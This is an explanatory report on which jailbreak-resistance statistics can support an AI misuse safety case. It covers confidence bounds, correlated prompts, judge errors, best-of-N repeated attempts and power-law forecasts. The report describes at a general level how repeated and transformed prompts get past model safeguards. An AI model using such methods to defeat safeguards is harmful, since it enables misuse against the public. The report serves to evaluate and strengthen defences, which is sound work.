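# What Numbers About Jailbreak Resistance Can Support in an AI Misuse Safety Case

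## Misuse safety cases and the numbers in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their policies for advanced AI models. A misuse safety case addresses the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. To argue that this risk is acceptable, a developer describes its safeguards, which are any measures that keep users from getting harmful help, and reports the results, usually as numbers, of tests in which people tried to get past them. A way of getting past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

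*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives (how safe is safe enough), the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold. A safety case concerns outcomes, so a developer who shows that it ran every recommended test must still explain why passing those tests means that the risk is low enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so reviewers, such as a company board or a regulator, treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them.

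### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). Other industries adopted the idea after disasters. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974. The accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry followed only after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men. Barrell, who ran the British regulator's offshore division at the time, remarked in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to gaps in the rules.

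Until then, assurance had mostly meant following set design rules. Under a safety case regime, the operator, who knows the plant best, works out what could go wrong and argues that its controls are enough. An independent regulator challenges the argument and can forbid the operation. Wilkinson thought the regime could not work without that challenge, and noted that inspectors had found poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were.

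Safety cases can also fail badly. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft and 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the aircraft's safety case. He listed several failings, including a habit of arguing that a system is safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reprints the list for its inspectors in *Safety cases*, and it expects licensees to identify the weak points of their own case, the key assumptions, and how far the conclusion depends on them. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

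### When the model can help

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted AI developers' possible safety arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system will behave well even though it could do harm, or, for far more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to move down this list as models improve.

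Inability is the simplest of these arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest routes to harm, turns each into test tasks, and shows that the model, even without safeguards, cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument doesn't depend on how well the model resists jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model still couldn't provide that help.

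That argument no longer works once the tests give the opposite result. In 2025, OpenAI reported that several evaluations put its models close to its high-risk threshold, and in May of that year Anthropic activated a stricter tier of protections, called ASL-3, for a new model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer in this position, which already knows that its model would give meaningful help towards large-scale harm without safeguards. The safety case therefore has to rest on the safeguards.

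A capability test measures the developer's own model, while a safeguard test requires the developer to forecast what outsiders with time and a motive will manage to do against that model. Those outsiders can also learn from each failed attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, says it is naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm because the company's own testers cannot, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. It proposes giving the testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

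Some safety engineers think AI developers rely too heavily on such tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model after it is finished. Aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests in which planes do not crash are only one part of the argument. An AI developer who argues that a finished model is safe because tests found no faults risks "paper safety", the field's term for a document that rubber-stamps a decision. If the criticism is right, AI safety cases use jailbreak numbers to support claims that aerospace engineers would support with years of design evidence.

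### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards, and the example from Clymer and colleagues includes most of the usual ones. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a model only shallowly, which is a reason to add other safeguards. Classifiers are programs that screen text. One checks each request before it reaches the model, another checks the request and the reply together, and either can block the exchange. Account bans depend on identity checks, which make it hard to open a new account. Staff also review logged incidents afterwards and report the worst users to the authorities. The developer also patches its models against jailbreaks. It gathers them from its logs, the internet and a bounty scheme that pays people to report them, and in this example it retrains its models every 24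 hours to resist them.

Any jailbreak number measures some subset of these layers. Testers who attack the model alone learn nothing about bans, but those who attack everything at once keep losing their accounts, so they spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become more erratic. The 2025 example solves this by leaving bans off in the main test, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have lost to their score. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get round the identity checks.

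### From testing to argument

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has set out how testing should feed into the argument. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* have five steps:

1. State the requirements: what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors the developer has in mind, and what it assumes.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. It can include measures that stop a user with access from getting harmful behaviour, measures that keep people out altogether, and maintenance that keeps the others effective.
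3. Document evidence that the safeguards suffice. This can come from red teams (people or programs engaged to attack the system), from existing sets of prompts or from automated attacks, and third parties should either gather it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

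Numbers first appear in the third step. The requirements determine what the numbers have to show, so a developer who wrote vague requirements will later have a precise figure and nothing to compare it with.

The figures come in five main kinds. The sentences below are invented, but a developer might write any of them.

- A success rate with its bound: "None of our 300 attack prompts succeeded, so with 95% confidence the true success rate is below 1%."
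- A curve extrapolated to more attempts: "From results at up to 1,000 attempts, we project that 100,000 attempts would succeed on fewer than 5% of harmful requests."
- A certificate, which is a mathematical proof covering every input in a defined set: "No addition of up to 20 words to any of these requests can get it past the filter."
- A record of testing hours: "Red teamers spent 3,000 hours on the system and found no universal jailbreak", that is, none that works across a wide range of harmful requests.
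- An evasion cost: "A skilled attacker needs about 40 hours to build a working jailbreak."

### What a claim has to state

A press release might include a simpler claim, such as "the model resists 99% of attacks." This claim is neither true nor false until what it measures is defined. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. Each estimates a quantity in a wider population, and that quantity has to be defined. For jailbreaks, the definition needs a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for combining single attempts. A safety case covers a particular system over a particular period, so its definition also needs the system version and the period.

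Without knowing which version was tested, a reader can't tell whether 99% describes the model with its classifiers running, the model alone, or a release the developer has since replaced. Settings also matter, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and the amount of randomness in its replies.

The attacker's budget can change the meaning even more. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this is about 60% for 90 attempts. Real attempts are not independent and requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only an illustration. The same researchers also sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model. A language model acting as judge counted no successes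 in the baseline test, but when the researchers drew 100 replies to each request, it counted a success on half of the requests. That share may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, and looking for a success among many replies can multiply a judge's false positives.

The word "attacks" is also ambiguous, because it can mean attempts or requests. If testers make 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and succeed exactly once on each request, the model has resisted 99% of attempts but failed on 100% of requests.

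The score also depends on which requests the testers chose. An average over a broad set of forbidden requests can hide complete failure on the few that the safety case is about. If 10 of 1,000 test requests concern dangerous pathogens, and the model helps with those 10 and refuses the other 990, it scores 99%.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tried one kind of attack with 50 requests on each of three open-weight models and changed only the judging procedure. The success rate was 96.0% when they checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7% when they used a trained classifier, and 2.7% when they used a language model with written scoring instructions. When they read the final replies from one of the attacked models, they found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request, which avoids any refusal phrase but helps nobody.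 The language model was not always stricter than the classifier, since on another attack it counted 37.3% successes where the classifier counted none. Without independent human labels, nobody can say how often each of them errs.

The period matters because attacks and patches continue after the test. Once a model is public, many more people look for jailbreaks, and some share what they find. Patches block some of these jailbreaks, but they also mean that the system in use in June is not quite the one testers attacked in March.

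A complete version of the claim might read: "Between 1 and 14 March, 20 contractors with no inside knowledge spent 40 hours each attacking version 4.1, with every public safeguard active. They tried 200 requests about pathogen production, and for two of them obtained answers that a panel of biologists judged useful." The resistance rate is still 99%, but the claim now has enough detail for an auditor to check it.

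### What it means for a number to bear weight

The longer claim still only describes a test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such descriptive claims from inferential claims, which extend to cases outside the test, and from evaluative claims, such as the claim that one system is safer than another. The conclusion of a safety case is evaluative, and it depends on a number if it would fail without that number.

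The top claim in the 2025 example is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of harm above a threshold. This is supported in part by the claim that the safeguard tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk over the next month. That claim depends on the test requests representing what real users would ask, the tested safeguards being a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and the red teamers being on average more competent than the novices whom the developer fears. If any of these assumptions is false, the measured effort of getting past the safeguards no longer gives an upper limit on the risk, and the top claim loses this support. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one of several ways to connect test results with release decisions.

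Many jailbreak numbers are useful without accurately estimating how often real attackers would succeed. An engineer who runs the same 500 prompts against an old classifier and a new one, and sees the success rate fall from 8% to 2%, has a reason to prefer the new one even if real attackers would do better against both. The comparison requires the same judge and the same budget for both classifiers, but the 2% doesn't have to match the real-world rate. Proving that a weakness exists requires only a single successful jailbreak, not a rate. As a rough test, a figure in a safety case is only an illustration if the developer would release the model even if the figure were ten times worse.

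Researchers disagree about how much these numbers can support. In a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If none of 300 prompts succeeds, that result still cannot exclude a success rate of 0.9%. The two figures measure different things, and to get from a success rate to a yearly risk, a developer has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much a jailbreak would help them. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold in 2024 because a quantitative one would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues did relate the two, using estimates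 meant to be cautious, and called the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

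## Success rates on fixed attack sets

Testing a model against a fixed attack set is the simplest way to measure its jailbreak resistance. Someone writes a list of attack prompts in advance and doesn't change it in response to the defence. Testers send each prompt to the model, and a judge (a person or a program) decides whether the reply gives harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the judge decides that it does. AdvBench, a public set that many researchers use, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model helps with 13 of them, the attack success rate is 2.5%.

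That figure describes 520 prompts. A safety case needs a claim about prompts nobody has sent yet, which is usually made with a confidence bound.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose each prompt is an independent trial with the same chance *p* of success. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound (1934) is the highest value of *p* at which a result with as few successes as observed would still occur at least 5% of the time. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

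The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983, gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate when 0 of 300 trials succeed. The exact formula gives 0.99%, so the result supports the claim "below 1%". A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct upper bound. If the true success rate were 1%, a developer would see no successful attacks in 300 attempts about one time in twenty. The confidence level is not the probability that this model's true rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what it was reasonable to believe about the rate before the test.

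Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change such beliefs. The paper compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of *p* and a harm rate half as high, and asks how much more likely a clean run is under the lower rate. With 520 prompts and *p* = 1%, a clean run is almost 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. With *p* = 0.1% it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean run hardly matters. The number of prompts required grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer:

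| Harm rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed so that a model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur examined eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts required in the top row, but none has enough for any lower row. Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This finding concerns the suites' size, not their quality, because the harm rates are assumptions and two of the suites measure something other than harmful help.

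Kaur also reports that a run with no successful attacks can be stronger evidence than a run with one, by a factor of 1.4 at a 1% success rate with 520 prompts. At that rate a tester should expect about five successes, so both results are evidence of a lower rate and therefore of safety. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single success becomes the stronger evidence, and it then indicates danger. The rates relevant to catastrophic misuse are probably in this lower range.

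A clean run is also weak evidence of safety if it would have been almost as likely on an unsafe model as on a safe one. In Kaur's example, a test succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If the test instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row would cut the odds less than eightfold. Developers need both rates to weigh a clean result. They can measure the rate for unsafe models by running the test on a reference model known to be vulnerable. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate because it requires a model that really is safe.

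### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and attack sets usually contain fewer independent trials than prompts. A large set might consist of 40 harmful requests, each worded in 25 ways. If none of those 1,000 prompts succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. But a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the next, so the later paraphrases add little information.

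Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 13. The 1,000 prompts then give as much information as 1,000/13, or about 77, independent prompts, and the bound rises to about 3.9%.

This shortcut is rough. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between groups of paraphrases and gives a bound of about 2.0% for the example. A very cautious developer could treat each request as one trial, as if all 25 paraphrases always succeeded or failed together, and would get a bound of 7.2%.

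So the bound lies between 0.3%, which would be right if the paraphrases were independent, and 7.2%, depending on how strongly paraphrases tend to succeed together. The developer can't estimate this correlation from a run in which every attack fails, because the results don't vary. They have to estimate it from another run, perhaps on an older model that some of the prompts do defeat.

A correlation of 0.5 falls within the range reported for two benchmarks from outside safety. For *Who Gets Named* (2026), researchers put 120 prompts to each of four models five times. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was about 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of industrial maintenance questions with about 45 variants of each underlying rule, reports a correlation near 0.9 and an effective sample size of about 130. At these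 correlations, the 1,000 prompts in the example would be equivalent to about 140 and 44 independent prompts, respectively.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the prompts in attack sets cluster by meaning. They found clusters in every set they examined, including HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. The clusters were stronger in prompts from Garak, a tool that scans models for weaknesses. In their experiments on four Garak sets, treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering can also change the measured success rate, because a large cluster dominates a simple average. Giving each cluster equal weight changed one estimate from 31% to 26%. Similarity of meaning is only a proxy for dependence, though, since two prompts that read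 quite differently may succeed for the same reason.

### Judges that miss harmful replies

A success only enters the count if the judge notices it. Two numbers describe a judge's errors: sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless replies that it passes. If π is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

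Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful replies (specificity 1, sensitivity 0.5). The true rate is then twice the reported rate, and the bound doubles too. If the judge flags none of 300 replies, the developer can say that fewer than 1% of such prompts produce a reply the judge would flag, and therefore that fewer than 2% produce a harmful one.

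Some widely used judges miss nearly half of successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges from published papers the same 1,040 replies, which came from one automated attack on two open-weight models. One of the researchers read all the replies and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The classifier that comes with HarmBench missed 21 of the 48. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 58 replies, close to the right total, but only 13 of them were among the 48. The filter also rated the newer model as clearly more vulnerable, while the HarmBench classifier rated the older one as slightly more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between the two. Another annotator might have labelled some replies differently, but the judges would still disagree with each other.

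General chat models can be worse judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three of them caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, while a dedicated safety classifier caught 97%, but one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful. If a judge catches only 6% of harmful replies, a result of 0 successes in 300 attempts shows only that the true success rate is below 17%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of AI agents handling transactions, states that a reported rate of 0% gives no bound on the true rate until someone has compared the judge with human labels.

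*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies and calculating a confidence interval for the corrected rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Anyone who reuses one set of error rates for several models must assume that the judge errs in the same way on each.

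A judge that makes different kinds of mistakes on different systems can distort comparisons between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful help on half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes differ between the two systems, the reported rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Attacks also change the replies that the judge reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with 6,642 human labels in which safety judges did little better than chance on replies produced under attack. The sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it was harder to judge than a normal mix and cannot show how many harmful replies that other judge missed.

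### One try or the best of many

Testers also have to decide how many tries each request gets. A paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The researchers who tested the new attack generated 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the established attack got a single reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Because the attacks got different numbers of tries, comparing the two percentages couldn't establish which was better.

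Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with a high level of randomness. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which used a slightly different judge, had reported 88% for the best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most. The number of tries can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when both had at most five tries per request.

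The number of tries also determines which quantity a clean result bounds. Suppose that testers send 300 requests 100 times each and never get a harmful reply. If replies to the same request are independent, the rule of three with *n* = 30,000 gives a bound of 0.01% on the chance that a single reply is harmful. A safety case is more likely to need the share of requests that an attacker with 100 tries could get answered. For that share, *n* is 300 and the bound is 1%, and an attacker with more than 100 tries may do better.

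Published figures often leave this unclear. In the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That count alone gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five replies to each prompt, and the card doesn't include how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Kaur thinks the rate per reply matters more, because users receive replies, but the rate per prompt seems more relevant to an attacker who can ask again. In a preliminary look at nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about how far results depended on one another.

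### Who the prompts stand for

A developer could fix the problems described so far by writing prompts that are unrelated to each other, measuring its judge's errors and matching the number of tries to the attacker it has in mind. The bound would then be correct for the population the prompts came from, but the calculation doesn't show that this population represents the prompts real attackers will use.

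The success rate on a fixed attack set can be far below a real attacker's, because attackers do not draw at random from a benchmark the way pollsters try to draw from the voters they want to know about. Attackers look for something that works and then keep using it. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of attack and a model resists 999 of them. A random sample from all thousand would show a success rate of about 0.1%, and in a set of 300 prompts, probably none would succeed. But an attacker who discovers the one remaining kind, or reads about it online, succeeds every time.

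Kaur makes the argument formally. Let *Q* be the distribution of test prompts and *P* the distribution of prompts in real use. A clean run on prompts from *Q* limits the average harm under *Q*. But the harmful cases may all lie in a region whose probability is near zero under *Q* and near one under *P*. Without an assumption that links *Q* and *P*, a clean run of any size puts no upper limit on harm in real use.

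Such an assumption is hard to check. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they were not designed to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

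This is why Chouldechova and colleagues make the distribution of harmful requests part of a success rate's definition. They consider two rates comparable only if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable, which rules out comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate. The second, measurement validity, requires the prompts and the judge to measure those quantities accurately.

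One analysis found that some prompts in published attack sets were not valid tests because they did not clearly ask for anything prohibited. One set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of its ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. The paper that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models, as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat an explicit prohibition.

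A developer can also train on public prompts, either deliberately or because they appear in text collected from the web. The model may then refuse those wordings without resisting others, so a low success rate on an old public set may reflect training on its prompts rather than broader resistance to jailbreaks.

A safety case can still use a bound from a fixed attack set, but only if it includes a separate argument, based on something other than the statistics, for why real attackers would do no better than the prompts in the set.

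### How the MLCommons benchmark defines its scores

A recent public benchmark shows these problems together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The test uses 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as hate, privacy violations and indiscriminate weapons. Eight open-weight models receive every seed once in plain form and once transformed by known jailbreaks. MLCommons keeps the transformed prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

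The baseline unsafe-response rate is the share of replies to plain seeds that violate a written standard, and the attack success rate is the same share for transformed seeds. MLCommons defines the Resilience Gap as the attack success rate minus the baseline. Across all models and hazards and the 11 attacks that counted, the baseline was 11.08% and the attack success rate was 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For indiscriminate weapons, the baseline was 3.65% and the attack success rate was 17.85%. That baseline represents only seven unsafe replies out of 192 (24 seeds on each of eight models).

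For most hazards, a reply violates the standard if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. This definition suits a general safety benchmark but is too broad for a misuse safety case, because a reply that merely approves of an attack doesn't help anyone carry it out.

The benchmark also gives grades. A system is "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its replies violate the standard. The other grades compare its rate with that of a fixed reference system:

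- Very Good: at most half the reference rate
- Good: between half and one and a half times the reference rate
- Fair: from one and a half times to less than three times the reference rate
- Poor: three times the reference rate or more

A "Good" grade means that the system is about as safe as the reference system, which may itself be weak. "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, but the seed set is too small to confirm that a system meets it. On the plain seeds, a system must have no violations to earn this grade, and 0 violations in 264 seeds gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

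The seeds also do not represent a wider population, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a random sample of each hazard. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 for each hazard, from which two reviewers chose 24, preferring short and direct ones. This is a sensible way to find requests that models usually refuse but might answer under a jailbreak, but it means that the 18.65% describes only these seeds and attacks.

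The benchmark's automated judge has a more serious problem. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Putting these error rates and the reported 18.65% into the correction gives an impossible true success rate of about minus 42%. The result is negative because a judge that flags 37.9% of harmless replies should flag at least that share of all replies, and this one flagged less than half that share. The error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark's replies in general, so they cannot be used to correct the reported figure.

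Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They expect errors that affect all systems equally to cancel out in the relative grades, but they acknowledge that some errors may affect systems differently. Three of the larger models gave fewer violating replies under attack than without it. Those models may be robust to the attacks, they may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies.

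### What fixed sets do well

These objections to fixed attack sets don't matter much when an engineer wants to check whether an old jailbreak has started working again. Software developers call this a regression test. The engineer is asking only about the attacks in the set, so the results don't need to generalize to other attacks, and testers can rerun the same set after every update.

Comparing two versions of a model under the same conditions is almost as safe, but it can take thousands of prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each version. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is under 23%. These figures assume a separate sample of prompts for each version. Testers who send the same prompts to both can compare the results prompt by prompt, which usually requires fewer.

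Fixed attack sets provide their strongest evidence when a defence fails. Failure against a published set matters even if the attacks in it aren't representative, because real attackers can use them too. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran one standard suite of attacks against more than 50 published defences for image classifiers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that they measured lower robustness than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Without designing a new attack for each defence, they showed that most of the published figures were too high.

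Passing a fixed set of attacks is limited evidence of robustness, since reported robustness often collapses once attackers adapt to the defence. A list of public jailbreaks represents only one group of attackers reasonably well, namely people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and give up if they fail. If a developer's threat model (the attackers it has in mind) includes such people, a recent test in which no attack on a good list succeeded is direct evidence about them, at least until someone publishes a new jailbreak.

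## Curves that predict success after many attempts

An attacker who fails once can send the same request again. With *N* independent tries, each with chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance within about 3,000.

Software can send thousands of tries, so a developer wants to know how well a model resists them. Testing at that scale is expensive, because 10,000 tries at each of 159 requests produce 1.59 million replies that a judge has to assess. Researchers therefore measure the success rate up to a smaller number of tries, fit a curve to the results and extend it.

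### Why the simple formula fails for a set of requests

The formula describes a single request, but requests differ in how often the model answers them. A model might answer one harmful request in a third of attempts and another in one attempt in a million. The attack succeeds on the easy requests within a few attempts, and the remaining requests take more and more attempts, so the overall success rate rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

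Suppose *p* varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. The Beta family is a flexible set of distributions between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. The density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more requests near *p* = 0, where they are hardest to break.

A request with success chance *p* is still unbroken after *N* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaging this over the distribution gives the share of all requests that are still unbroken:

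share unbroken = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* *p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1) d*p* / B(α, β) = B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β)

Here B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The extra factor (1 − *p*)^*N* only raises one exponent, which is why the integral is again a Beta function. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, the result is

share unbroken = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *N*) / Γ(α + β + *N*)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α).

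The exponent −α reflects how many requests have a very small *p*. After *N* tries, the attack has broken most requests with *p* well above 1/*N* and few with *p* well below it. Near zero, the density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so the share of requests with *p* below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*^(−α), a relation called a power law.

If α = 0.5 and β = 3, the average chance of success on one try is 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. The constant Γ(3.5)/Γ(3) is about 1.66, so the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries is 1.66/√100, or 16.6%, by the approximation and 16.4% by the exact formula. The table compares this with a set in which every request has the same 14% chance.

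| Tries per request | Requests broken if all have the same chance | Requests broken if the chance follows Beta(0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 53.5% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 83.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 94.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 98.3% |

The middle column also gives the chance of at least one success when an attacker uses each try on a different, randomly chosen request. So someone who would be content with any harmful answer gets one much sooner than someone who needs a particular answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the random-request case separately.

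In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked whether differences between requests produce the power laws that researchers had observed. For any single request, the chance of continued failure should fall exponentially with the number of tries. The average over many requests follows a power law only if enough of them have a very small *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, lacked that tail of hard requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

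### Tests with repeated requests

This line of work began with best-of-*N* jailbreaking, in which a program repeats a request with small random variations until a reply is harmful or *N* tries have run out. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests that ask for something harmful directly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, a single try with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of them. The success rate was 41% with 100 tries and 78% with 10,000.

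Forecasts based on only the first 1,000 tries missed the success rate after 10,000 tries by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text. For images and audio, forecasts of the rate after 7,200 tries missed by an average of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were good for models that ended with low success rates but consistently too low for those that ended with high ones. The fitted curve assumes that the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law in the number of tries. When nearly all requests are broken, this curve is almost the same as the Beta result, but the two differ at lower success rates.

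Feng and colleagues fitted the Beta distribution itself. They used the same 159 requests with 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 tries per request, so they knew the true success rate at 1,000 tries, and then forecast that rate from only 100 tries. Their best forecast multiplies the measured share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/1,000)^α. In the worked example, this gives 16.4% × 0.316 = 5.2%, which matches the table.

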